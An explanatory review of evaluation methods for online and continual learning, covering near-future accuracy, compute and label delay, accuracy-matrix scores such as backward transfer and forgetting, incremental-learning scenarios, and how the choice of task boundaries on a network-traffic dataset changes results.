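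Whether such a model is bad depends on what it is used for. If the system receives the correct location of each photo before the next photo arrives, repeating that location is a sensible prediction, and 82% is a fair measure of the service. Hammoud and colleagues call the correlations spurious because researchers use online accuracy to measure adaptation to new conditions, and a model that copies the last label has not learned what the new landmarks look like.

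### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to test the model on an example a little further ahead. Let *f<sub>t</sub>* be the model after it has trained on example *t*. Online accuracy tests *f<sub>t</sub>* on example *t* + 1. Near-future accuracy tests it on example *t* + 1 + *S* and averages the results in the same way, so the two measures are identical when *S* = 0. They choose *S* by running the blind classifier with increasing gaps and taking the smallest gap at which it does no better than chance. This was 256 examples on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC, where 16,384 photos span less than two days on average.

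With the gap in place, the two models trained on recent examples lost about 70 points on CGLM, while those trained on random past examples scored about the same as before. The ranking reversed on both streams. Hammoud and colleagues then compared five methods that draw on all past data, allowing ten updates per batch on CGLM and five on CLOC. The best reached a near-future accuracy of 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. They concluded that remembering the past helps a model adapt, which is a stronger claim than saying online accuracy is unreliable.

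The main weakness of near-future accuracy is that real drift inside the gap also lowers it. Suppose the concept changes abruptly every 1,000 examples and a learner adapts almost instantly, scoring 90% on the current concept and 10% on one it has not yet seen. Its online accuracy is about 90%. With a gap of *S* = 256, about a quarter of the tests come from the next concept, so its near-future accuracy is about 70%. The 20-point difference comes from changes that no learner could have known about.

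Choosing the smallest adequate *S* limits this problem, but the selection rule can fail on a drifting stream. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) argues that any stream with concept drift also has temporal dependence, because earlier examples carry information about which concept is current. Suppose that labels are drawn independently, with 90% A during one concept and 90% B during the next. Even without albums or bursts, a blind classifier does well by repeating the most common recent label, and its accuracy falls to chance only when the gap is about half as long as a concept. The rule would then choose an *S* that puts about half the tests after the next drift.

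On CGLM and CLOC, the stable scores of models trained on random past examples are only weak evidence that little drift occurs within the gaps, because a model that gives all of history equal weight hardly follows recent changes. A stronger check would use a learner that tracks real drift but cannot see recent labels, but such a learner is difficult to build.

The evidence for the metric still comes largely from these 2023 experiments, which used two photo streams and image networks of that period. Online accuracy remains in use. For example, *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* reported nearly double the previous best accuracy on CLOC, measured on the unfiltered next image. That gain could reflect better recognition of places, better use of repeated labels, or both.

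### When the stream does not wait

The standard loop pauses the stream while the learner trains. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) keep the stream moving. They assign each method a value *k*, the computation it needs for one training step divided by the computation plain experience replay needs, and assume that replay exactly keeps pace with the stream. A method with *k* = 3 therefore finishes an update only once every three batches. Until then, its old model predicts the incoming batches, and the method never trains on the ones it missed.

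They ran seven methods on CLOC with batches of 128 photos and a memory of 40,000.

| Method | Difference from plain replay | Cost *k* | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | None | 1 | 20.3% |
| ACE | Different loss for new and stored examples | 1 | 19.4% |
| LwF | Stays close to an earlier model's predictions | 1.33 | 18.7% |
| RWalk | Penalises changes to important weights | 2 | 16.1% |
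| MIR | Selects which stored examples to replay | 2.5 | 11.9% |
| PoLRS | Trains three copies to set the learning rate | 3 | 13.6% |
| GSS | Selects a diverse set of examples to store | 6 | 9.1% |

Accuracy falls almost in order of training computation, but the delay was not the only reason that the slower methods did badly. Ghunaim and colleagues also ran a slow stream, where every method could train on every batch, and gave replay extra training steps to match each rival's computation. Replay then beat GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5. GSS and MIR lost even to replay without the extra steps. The ranking of RWalk did depend on timing, because on the slow stream it beat plain replay and lost only when replay had the same computation. A researcher who ignored training computation would have reported RWalk as an improvement.

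These rankings apply to only one stream speed. On hardware three times as fast, PoLRS would keep up with the same stream without delay. Ghunaim and colleagues also scored unfiltered online accuracy, which rewards copying recent labels. A method that runs two batches late has less chance to copy the latest labels, so part of its penalty may come from losing this shortcut rather than from failing to follow drift. The experiments on late labels support this explanation.

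### Labels that arrive late

A bank may confirm a fraud weeks after the transaction, and a lender learns of a default months after making the loan. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes labels that arrive immediately, arrive late, or never arrive. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) find that most online-learning methods still assume immediate labels.

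Late labels make the learner itself worse. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a replay learner that predicted each batch of images as it arrived but received the labels *d* batches later. On CLOC, online accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 15.8% with a delay of 10 batches, 12.8% with 50 and 11.7% with 100. On CGLM, a delay of 10 batches lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, and increasing the delay to 100 batches lowered it by only 1.5 more.

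For a learner that trains only on labelled data, delaying the labels is nearly the same experiment as measuring near-future accuracy, because in both cases the model must predict an example without the labels of those just before it. On CGLM, the gap *S* equals four batches, and most of the accuracy loss comes within the first ten batches of delay. On CLOC, *S* equals 128 batches, and accuracy was still falling at a delay of 100. The two studies agree, although they are not fully independent, since they share three authors and both streams. Together they suggest that much of the accuracy lost to a short delay comes from losing repeated labels.

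Delay can also reduce accuracy when there is real drift. Csaba and colleagues also used a dataset of American yearbook portraits, in which men's appearance changed markedly in the 1970s. Without delay, the learner's accuracy dipped slightly at that point and soon recovered, but with delays of 10 and 50 batches it fell further and recovered later.

The images arrive on time, so a learner could use them before their labels come. Csaba and colleagues tried 12 existing methods for doing so, and none beat the plain replay learner given the same computation. They had more success with a method that uses the new images only to select the most similar-looking labelled examples for replay. It recovered all of the accuracy lost to label delay on CGLM at a delay of 10 batches, but only a third on CLOC.

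Delayed labels also delay the score, which is a separate problem for the evaluator. If a bank learns after 30 days whether each transaction was fraudulent, the score it computes on 1 June covers predictions only up to 2 May, and a drift on 10 May does not yet affect it. Prati and de Faria show that this lateness is the only distortion as long as neither the length of the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or the label. They cite a 2026 comparison by Parreira and Prati across eleven datasets and seven levels of delay, in which measured performance fell as the delay grew.

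The score is biased when the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive, and waiting does not remove the bias. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom would default. Its model rejects 150 people, including 100 who would default, and the lender sees outcomes only for the 850 it accepts. Of these, 750 repay, so measured accuracy is 88%, while true accuracy is 85%. Measured recall for defaulters is 0%, because the model missed every defaulter the lender observes, while true recall is 50%. A delay that depends on the label causes a similar bias. If frauds are confirmed sooner than legitimate transactions, the labels received so far contain too many frauds.

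Prati and de Faria propose counting each unlabelled example provisionally, using the model's estimated probability for each class, and replacing the estimate when the label arrives. The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability of default do default. In their experiments, the correction recovered recall in some real settings but only partly recovered precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and F1. It also needs some labels from the rejected group, because otherwise a lender can't check the estimates for the people it rejects. The lender can obtain these labels by accepting a small random sample of applicants its model would reject, at the cost of some bad loans.

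## How continual-learning evaluation scores retention of past concepts

An evaluator who wants to check in June whether a traffic forecaster still predicts December traffic accurately has to test it on December data that it never trained on. Continual-learning evaluation collects the results of such tests for every concept in one table.

### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out the procedure and the three scores that much later work uses:

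1. The evaluator divides the stream into *T* tasks.
2. From each task, the evaluator holds out a test set.
3. The learner trains on the tasks in order, and the evaluator saves a copy of the model after each one.
4. The evaluator tests every saved copy on every test set, including those of tasks the copy has not yet met.

The results fill the accuracy matrix *R*, in which *R(i,j)* is the score on task *j* after training through task *i*. Each row contains one saved model's scores on every task, and each column contains the scores on one task as training proceeds. The diagonal holds the score on each task just after the learner trained on it. Entries below the diagonal measure retention, and entries above it measure performance on tasks the learner has not yet trained on. With 20 tasks, the evaluator runs 400 tests. Some researchers, including Cossu and colleagues, swap the two indices, so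 their last column corresponds to the last row here.

Suppose a learner is given three tasks. Each uses different inputs but requires a choice between the same two labels, so guessing scores 0.50.

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After task 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After task 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The learner masters each task while training on it. Its score on task 1 falls by 0.25 after it trains on tasks 2 and 3, and its score on task 2 falls by 0.05 after it trains on task 3.

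### Average accuracy, backward transfer and forward transfer

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

ACC = [*R(T,1)* + *R(T,2)* + … + *R(T,T)*] / *T*

Backward transfer is the mean change in the score on each earlier task since the learner finished training on it:

BWT = {[*R(T,1)* − *R(1,1)*] + … + [*R(T,T−1)* − *R(T−1,T−1)*]} / (*T* − 1)

Forward transfer is the mean score on each task just before the learner trains on it, minus the score *b* that the network had on that task at random initialisation:

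FWT = {[*R(1,2)* − *b(2)*] + … + [*R(T−1,T)* − *b(T)*]} / (*T* − 1)

In the example, ACC is (0.70 + 0.85 + 0.92)/3, or about 0.82. BWT is (−0.25 − 0.05)/2 = −0.15, and the negative sign means forgetting. With *b* at 0.50, FWT is 0 because learning the first two tasks did not improve accuracy on the next one before training on it began. FWT uses only the score before training, so it does not measure whether earlier tasks help a learner pick up a new one faster.

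ACC mixes how well the learner learned with how much it kept. The mean of the diagonal, often called learning accuracy, measures the first part, and the definitions imply that

ACC = learning accuracy + BWT × (*T* − 1)/*T*

Here learning accuracy is 0.92, and 0.92 − 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.82. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues show that average accuracy (ACC) alone can't distinguish a fully plastic model that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second from a fully rigid model with the opposite scores, because both average 50%.

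BWT can also mislead when used alone. A learner that scores 0.60 on every task at every stage has a BWT of 0, the same as a learner that forgets nothing, and an FWT of 0.10, so it beats the first learner on both. But its ACC is only 0.60, because it has learned almost nothing and has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest using BWT and FWT to choose between models with similar ACC, which would rule out this comparison. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) also reports the gain from training on each task, *R(k,k)* − *R(k−1,k)*. This gain is 0.40 and 0.42 on the first learner's second and third tasks, and 0 for the constant learner.

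A similar pattern appears in an experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who made 20 tasks by rotating MNIST digits by a different angle for each task. They compared naive fine-tuning, one small network per task, and their own method, GEM, which stores past examples and corrects any update that would raise the loss on them.

| Learner | ACC, one pass | BWT, one pass | ACC, five passes | BWT, five passes |
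|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| Separate networks | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GEM | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.89 | −0.02 |

The separate networks cannot forget, because training on one task doesn't change the network for another, but each has only a twentieth of the hidden units and learns its task poorly. Fine-tuning also seems to forget little after a single pass over the data. By the identity above, its learning accuracy is only about 0.61 after one pass, compared with about 0.81 after five. Fine-tuning therefore loses much more accuracy after five passes partly because it learned the tasks better in the first place.

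### Forgetting and intransigence

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a pair of scores to separate the two kinds of failure. Forgetting on task *j* after training through task *k* is the best score the learner ever had on *j* before task *k*, minus its score now:

*F(k,j)* = max[*R(1,j)*, …, *R(k−1,j)*] − *R(k,j)*

The evaluator averages this over the earlier tasks. Intransigence is the inability to learn a new task, which they measure against a reference model:

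*I(k)* = *a\*(k)* − *R(k,k)*

Here *a\*(k)* is the accuracy on task *k* of a model trained on the data from tasks 1 to *k* together. If this reference scored 0.95 on task 3 in the example, the first learner's intransigence there would be 0.03 and the constant learner's 0.35. The reference needs all the past data at once, which may not be available for a real stream. Chaudhry and colleagues accept an approximation when training the reference would take too many resources.

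Their results show how far apart the two scores can be. A network learned five pairs of MNIST digits, one pair at a time, and then had to classify any digit from zero to nine. One method was a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

| Learner | Final accuracy | Mean forgetting | Intransigence on the last pair |
|---|---|---|---|
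| Naive fine-tuning | 38.0% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| EWC | 55.8% | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| EWC with 10 stored images per earlier digit | 79.7% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

EWC kept most of what it had learned but could hardly learn the last pair. Storing a few images raised its final accuracy by 24 points but also increased its forgetting from 0.08 to 0.14. Ranking these learners by forgetting alone would have put EWC without stored images first.

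### Definitions that differ between papers

Two papers can report different numbers under the same name for the same matrix, partly because some scores use only the last row and others use every row. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) defines accuracy as the mean of the entries on and below the diagonal, so that the score reflects performance at every stage. In the example, this mean is 5.12/6, or 0.85, compared with an ACC of 0.82. *CL-VISTA* (2026), a video question-answering benchmark, includes a score that averages accuracy over the tasks seen so far after each stage and then averages those results, which gives 0.87.

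The versions that use all rows give more weight to early tasks. Task 1 supplies three of the six entries in the lower triangle, and task 3 supplies only one. In the average of averages, task 1 has 61% of the weight and task 3 has 11%. ACC weights the three tasks equally, but it doesn't measure how the learner performed before the end of training.

Definitions of backward transfer vary even more. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues average the change on old tasks after every stage instead of only the last. In the example this also gives −0.15, but only by coincidence. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which uses real-world photographs, defines backward transfer as the mean of the entries below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted, which gives 0.78 in the example. It defines forward transfer as the mean of the entries above the diagonal, which gives 0.50 instead of 0. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong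 Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (2025) computes forward transfer by subtracting the score of a model trained from scratch on the task, so a model that has not yet seen the task will nearly always get a negative value.

The other main difference is that BWT measures a loss from the score just after learning, while Chaudhry and colleagues measure it from the best earlier score. In their four-task example, the score on task 1 goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. BWT gives a loss of 0.2 and their measure gives 0.3, because learning the second task raised the score on the first before later tasks lowered it. Cossu and colleagues define BWT as minus forgetting, which is right only if forgetting is also measured from the score just after learning. Measured from the best earlier score, average forgetting is at least as large as −BWT, and the two are equal only if no earlier task reached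 a new peak between the stage that taught it and the final stage. Neither earlier task did so in the three-task example, so both measures give 0.15.

Even measures based on the best score differ. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) includes the final score in the maximum, so forgetting is never negative and an improvement on one task cannot offset a loss on another. If task 2 in the example had ended at 0.95 instead of 0.85, BWT would be −0.10 and Chaudhry and colleagues' forgetting would be 0.10, but the 2026 paper's version would be 0.125. Readers can compute whichever version they need when researchers publish the whole matrix, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did.

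The matrix still leaves out some of what a model retains, because it records only whether each answer was right. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) describes two models that both misclassify an image from an old class. One assigns the correct class a probability of 0.48, just below the 0.49 it assigns to the class it chooses, and the other assigns the correct class 0.05. Their entries in *R* are the same, although the first model has nearly kept the old class and the second has almost entirely lost it.

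### Whether the learner knows which task it faces

The same tasks can produce very different matrices depending on what the learner knows at test time. van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, distinguish three settings, which they illustrate with the five pairs of MNIST digits:

- **Task-incremental learning** tells the learner which task each test example comes from. Shown a three, the learner knows that the answer is either two or three.
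- **Domain-incremental learning** does not tell the learner the task, but every task has the same possible answers. The learner might have to label each digit as even or odd.
- **Class-incremental learning** does not tell the learner the task, and each task brings new classes. The learner has to pick one of all ten digits.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran the same methods in all three settings, using similar networks and 20 random assignments of digits to pairs. The figures are the mean accuracy over all five pairs at the end, which is ACC as a percentage.

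| Learner | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Experience replay, 100 images per digit | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Training on all pairs together | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

Fine-tuning scored almost exactly 20% in the class-incremental setting, which is what a network would score by getting the last pair of digits right and everything else wrong. The domain-incremental figure of 60% is what a network would score by guessing on the four old pairs and answering perfectly on the last. EWC and replay perform equally well when the learner is given the task, but their scores differ by 68 points when it has to choose among all ten digits.

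The researchers suggest that EWC fails there because it preserves only what the network learned within each pair. The network learned to tell zero from one and later two from three, but it never had to tell one from two. Replay mixes digits from different pairs in the same round of training, so the network can learn that comparison. The network doesn't need the comparison when it knows which pair a digit comes from.

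In the task-incremental setting, an evaluator can also avoid forgetting entirely by giving each task its own network. On the digit pairs, separate networks with the same total number of weights as the shared one reached 99.6%, more than EWC or replay. On ten groups of classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, they reached 76.8%. EWC reached 76.3%, 15 points better than naive fine-tuning but no better than separate networks. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias therefore regard separate networks, rather than naive fine-tuning, as the proper baseline when the learner knows the task.

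Chaudhry and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where each task contains a single class, the task label reveals the answer. Mundt and colleagues object more generally that such tests depend on an oracle that supplies the task label. Whether a deployed system has such an oracle depends on the concept. A traffic forecaster can identify Christmas from the date, but a fraud detector receives no label for the criminal scheme, if any, that a transaction belongs to.

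The class-incremental setting adds its own distortion because the test gets harder as classes accumulate. Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* with a classifier that guesses at random. With five tasks of two classes each, its accuracy on the first task is 50% after task 1, 25% after task 2 and 10% after task 5. Its average forgetting at the end is 16 percentage points, although it never learned anything. They propose dividing accuracy and forgetting by the random classifier's values and rescaling the results. This makes different stages of one run comparable, but they chose the scale so that the corrected scores after the last task equal the original ones. Forgetting is usually reported after the last task, so the usual figure still includes the effect of the growing number of classes.

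Absolute figures are also hard to compare between laboratories, even within one setting, so comparisons within one experiment are much safer. EWC reached 55.8% on the ten-digit problem in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment and 20.6% in the later one. The experiments used different network and batch sizes, and Chaudhry and colleagues used their own variant of EWC, so the papers do not show which difference caused the gap.

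### What the matrix takes for granted

The matrix and the scores computed from it rely on four assumptions. These are reasonable for an image collection that researchers have split into parts, but any of them can fail on a natural stream.

The evaluator must know where each task ends in order to save the model at that point and draw each test set from a single concept. Van de Ven and Tolias warned that their three settings no longer apply if one task blends gradually into the next. The 2022 paper removes this limit by letting each training example come from a mixture of concepts, but the evaluator still has to know the underlying concepts to build a test set for each. The next section shows how much the scores can depend on where the evaluator draws the boundaries in a natural stream. A concept can also recur in a later task. If task 3 repeated task 1, a learner that had completely forgotten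 task 1 would relearn it just before the final test, and its BWT on task 1 would be close to zero despite the forgetting.

**Stored test data.** Scoring retention usually requires access to test data from every task so far, as *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) states. The evaluator needs this data even when the learner's memory is limited, and privacy rules that prevent an operator from replaying old records may also prevent it from keeping them for tests. Held-out examples also can't be used for training. The streaming version of *The CLEAR Benchmark* turns each old test set into training data for the next stage, so it can measure performance only on later data, not retention. The test sets must also be large enough, since with 100 test examples, the drop from 0.90 to 0.85 on task 2 amounts to five images.

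A fall in *R(i,j)* counts as forgetting only if the correct answers for task *j* have not changed, meaning there has been no real drift. A later section covers streams with real drift.

ACC weights every task equally, whatever its size or importance, so two weeks of Christmas traffic would count as much as a whole teaching term. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* instead weights tasks by the size of their test sets. If task 1 in the example had 8,000 test examples and the other two had 1,000 each, this would lower average accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74. But test-set size often depends on how the data happened to be collected, and an operator may care more about how often each kind of input will arrive. If 90% of future inputs resembled task 3 and 5% resembled each of the others, the same final model would be right about 91% of the time.

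## Where one task ends and the next begins

The accuracy matrix needs tasks, but a natural stream isn't divided into tasks, so the evaluator has to choose the boundaries. In *CESNET-TimeSeries24*, Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2025) published 40 weeks of traffic from CESNET3, the Czech academic network, covering October 2023 to July 2024. They found that the traffic follows weekends, holidays, terms and exam periods. An evaluator could treat each term, each month, or each stretch between two alarms of a drift detector as a task. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that methods that locate boundaries automatically still need a criterion from the experimenter, and that different criteria produce different boundaries.

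### Three cuts of the same forty weeks

Filat and colleagues measured how much the choice matters on this dataset. Using the 100 addresses with the densest records, they trained a small transformer, a type of neural network, to predict the average connection length in the next ten minutes from the previous two days of traffic. They cut the 40 weeks into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so a given task, such as the fifth, begins on the same weekday in every cut. They used 80% of the samples in each task for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 10% for testing.

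The network was trained in four ways: naive fine-tuning, experience replay, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and learning without forgetting (LwF). EWC protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and LwF keeps the network's predictions close to those of a copy saved before the new task.

The table shows the average squared error, multiplied by 1,000, and backward transfer (BWT). Because lower error is better, Filat and colleagues reverse the subtraction in BWT so that a negative value still means forgetting.

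| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | BWT, 9 days | BWT, 30 days | BWT, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | +0.36 | +0.10 | −5.65 |
| Experience replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | +1.67 | +0.45 | −1.95 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | +0.60 | +0.11 | +0.75 |
| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | +0.89 | +0.21 | +0.62 |

With 9-day tasks, a researcher would report that none of the four methods forgets on average and that replay has the best BWT. With 44-day tasks, replay and fine-tuning both forget, and every method's average error is 2.5 to 2.9 times its value with 30-day tasks. EWC has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. The methods' errors differ by at most 7% with 9-day and 30-day tasks, and the results don't include the spread over repeated runs, so those rankings may be noise. The increase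 in error with 44-day tasks is much too large to be noise.

### Changing the score and changing the learner

Moving the task boundaries can change a retention score even when the model stays the same. Suppose a learner passes through a stream once and ignores task boundaries. It always gets 90% of held-out examples right from the month it has just finished, 70% from the month before, 60% from two months back and 55% from three months back. After four months, its average accuracy is 69% whether the evaluator uses one-month or two-month tasks, but its BWT differs. With one-month tasks, accuracy on the first three has fallen by 35, 30 and 20 percentage points, so BWT is about −28 points. With two-month tasks, accuracy on the first task falls from 80% when that task ends to 57.5% at the end of the stream, so BWT is −22.5 points. The measured loss is smaller with two-month tasks because BWT leaves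 out forgetting that happens before a task ends.

Korte and colleagues predict this pattern, in which accuracy on each example stays the same but forgetting and transfer change, for any learner whose updates do not depend on where the stream is cut into tasks. Many continual-learning methods do depend on the cut. At each boundary, EWC recomputes which weights matter and LwF saves a new copy of the network, and a replay method may use the boundary to decide which examples to store. Even fine-tuning depended on the cut in Filat and colleagues' experiment, because the network trained repeatedly on each task's data until its validation error stopped improving, so the cut determined which weeks of data it trained on together.

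Korte and colleagues examined this effect by simulating a teacher network, whose weights moved along a fixed path, and a student network that learned to imitate its outputs. They sampled the path at 5, 10 or 50 points, treated each point as a task and divided the same 10,000 training examples among the tasks. Compared with fewer tasks, 50 tasks left the student with higher error on the parts of the path least like its end, but the student retained the parts similar to the end better. Dividing the path into more tasks therefore changed which parts the student forgot, even though the student used no protection against forgetting that could have reacted to the task boundaries.

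Results on image benchmarks are mixed on whether shorter tasks help. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found that less data per task tended to give higher accuracy and better backward transfer (BWT) on permuted digits and on CIFAR-100. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) divided the 200 classes of an image collection into 5, 10 or 20 tasks, and every method performed worse as the number of tasks grew. Unlike the first experiment, the second also reduced the number of classes in each task.

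Splitting data into tasks can hurt performance even without drift. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) split an image collection into 4, 8 or 12 random chunks with the same distribution. A combination of models built to retain everything from every chunk still did worse than a model trained on the accumulated data, because no model in the combination had seen all the images together. A retention score would not count this loss as forgetting.

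### What else changed at 44 days

Filat and colleagues conclude that the temporal partition alone can change the results. They held the stream, the network and the training budget fixed, but changing the partition also changed the scale of the targets and the test data.

Forgetting explains only a small part of the higher error at 44 days. EWC and LwF have positive BWT there, so on average they did slightly better on earlier tasks at the end than just after learning them, yet their error was about 2.5 times as high as at 30 days. For fine-tuning, removing BWT from the average error gives an estimate of the error just after each task, assuming that the average is the final model's mean error over all tasks. This estimate rises from about 10.7 at 30 days to about 26 at 44 days, so roughly three quarters of the increase in average error was present before any forgetting.

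Filat and colleagues divided the values in each task by the largest value in its training data, so the same forecasting mistake can have a different squared error in different cuts. A miss of 10 seconds counts as 0.01 if the largest value is 100 seconds and as 0.0025 if it is 200. A longer task is more likely to contain an extreme value, so this scaling should usually make errors look smaller in cuts with longer tasks. It could explain part of the improvement from 9 to 30 days, but it probably makes the jump in error at 44 days look smaller.

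Scaling can also create drift that is not in the traffic. If a connection length of 50 seconds becomes a target of 0.5 in one task and 0.25 in another, a network that has adjusted to the second scale may do worse on the first, which would appear as forgetting in the matrix.

The test data may matter more. Suppose the tasks start on 9 October 2023, the first day of data, and each test set is the last 10% of its task. The 44-day cut then has six test periods of about four days, including 31 December to 4 January and 28 March to 1 April, the Easter weekend. The 30-day cut has nine test periods of three days, none of which includes New Year's Day or Easter. A network that serves universities behaves differently on holidays, which would fall in a third of the test periods in the 44-day cut and hardly any in the 30-day cut.

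The choice of cut also affects whether a recording fault falls in test or training data. Koumar and colleagues report that one of the network's monitoring probes was broken from 21 May to 4 June 2024. On the same assumptions, this period covers almost all of the eighth test set in the 30-day cut but falls only in training data in the 44-day cut.

The published numbers aren't enough to separate these causes. A cleaner experiment would divide all targets by one constant and test every model on the same held-out dates. Repeating it with several starting days would show how much the result depends on which dates fall at the end of a task.

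### Measuring how fragile a cut is

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to examine a cut before training any model. They describe each cut with two profiles:

- **The plasticity profile** is the collection of distances between the data in each task and the data in the next. Large distances mean that the learner will face abrupt changes.
- **The stability profile** is the collection of distances between tasks that are further apart in time. Small distances mean that earlier patterns come back, and large ones mean that the future looks unlike the past.

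The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in the values of one task that would produce the distribution of values in the other. Boundary-profile sensitivity (BPS) measures how much both profiles change when each boundary moves at random by up to a day. A high BPS means that the profiles depend heavily on exactly where the boundaries are placed.

Misplacing a task boundary by one day changes a short task more than a long one. Suppose traffic is 10 units every day until a changepoint and 20 every day after it, and an evaluator cuts four 9-day tasks with the middle boundary exactly at the change. The distances between neighbouring tasks are 0, 10 and 0. If the middle boundary moves one day later, one of the ten days in the second task has the higher traffic, and the distances become 1, 9 and 0. With 44-day tasks, the same move gives the second task one higher-traffic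 day in 45, and the distances become about 0.2, 9.8 and 0.

BPS on the real traffic follows this pattern, averaging 0.12 for the 9-day cut, 0.08 for the 30-day cut and 0.06 for the 44-day cut. The spread between addresses is about as large as these averages, but the order stayed the same when Filat and colleagues moved all boundaries by two days. The cut with the worst error is therefore the most robust by BPS. The profiles of the 30-day and 44-day cuts are also closer to each other than those of the 9-day and 30-day cuts, although their errors differ far more.

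This undermines the claim that structural differences between cuts predict differences in scores, but it does not contradict the definition of BPS, which concerns small movements of the boundaries and does not predict how hard a cut will be. To test BPS, researchers would have to retrain the models after moving the boundaries by a day and check whether the scores of the 9-day cut vary the most. Filat and colleagues recomputed only the profiles and BPS after their two-day shift.

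### Scoring retention by date

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by holding out examples from the whole stream and grouping the results by date. *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (Cai, Sener and Koltun, 2021) did this for CLOC, the stream of dated photographs. They held out a random 1% of the images, saved the model after one third, two thirds and all of the stream, and plotted each saved model's accuracy against how far back in time the test images were taken. Ghunaim and colleagues also held out 1% of CLOC, sampled evenly across time steps.

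The learner in the earlier example gets a curve that falls from 90% for the newest month to 70%, 60% and 55% for older months. The curve is the same whether the evaluator uses one-month or two-month tasks, and all learners are tested on the same images, however they divide their training. The evaluator still has to group nearby dates to get a stable estimate, but the grouping affects only how detailed the curve is. One percent of CLOC is about 390,000 images over roughly ten years, or about 750 a week, which is enough to estimate a weekly accuracy near 18% to within about 3 points.

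Hammoud and colleagues average the curve into one number for their retention scores, which loses much of this information. A model that is accurate on the last two years and fails on all earlier ones could get the same score as one that is moderately accurate on every year.

Ordering data by date does not by itself remove task boundaries. *The CLEAR Benchmark* orders its photographs by time but then divides them into buckets, trains on one bucket after another, and computes its transfer scores from a matrix indexed by bucket.

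When accuracy is plotted by date, low accuracy on old photographs may mean that the model has forgotten them, that it never learned them or that they are harder. Testing a model saved in the same period on those photographs can help to distinguish these explanations, but three saved models over ten years allow few such comparisons. Selecting the held-out photographs at random can also inflate measured accuracy, since a held-out photograph may come from an album whose other photographs were in the training data.

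Data from a single date can reflect several concepts. If a traffic forecaster does badly on data from late December, an evaluator cannot tell from the curve whether the model has lost something about winter, about holidays or about that particular year. Finding out requires comparing several Decembers, which means grouping the data by a hypothesis about what recurs. If the correct answers have changed since then, low accuracy on old data may be a sign of successful adaptation.

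### Windows and resets

Prequential evaluation needs no tasks, but a window or fading factor also divides the stream by determining which examples count as current. Cossu and colleagues empty the window at each drift, which creates a boundary like the one between tasks. They knew where these boundaries were and also gave this information to the neural networks they tested.

On a natural stream, a drift detector would have to trigger the window reset, and a late alarm can improve the score. Suppose a learner gets half its predictions wrong for 300 examples after a drift and 10% wrong from then on. If the evaluator empties the window at the drift, the error over the next 1,000 examples is 22%. If the detector fires 300 examples late, the new window starts after the bad period and its expected error is 10%, so the new concept's score leaves out the errors the learner made while adapting.

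The choice of window or reset point is easier to correct than the choice of tasks. If a researcher publishes the loss on every example, anyone can recompute the score with another window or reset point, since the predictions stay the same. Changing the tasks for EWC or replay usually requires retraining the models.

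## Tracking forgetting over time

The accuracy matrix has one row per task because the evaluator tests the model only after each task. For the five pairs of MNIST digits, this may mean five tests in a run of about 2,500 weight updates. The model could forget an old task and recover it between two tests without changing average accuracy (ACC) or backward transfer (BWT).

### Testing after every update

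De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested the model after every update. They trained a network with experience replay on Split-MiniImagenet, which has 100 classes of photographs split into 20 tasks of five classes each. Accuracy on the first task fell steeply whenever a new task began, then partly recovered. They called this temporary loss of performance on old tasks the stability gap.

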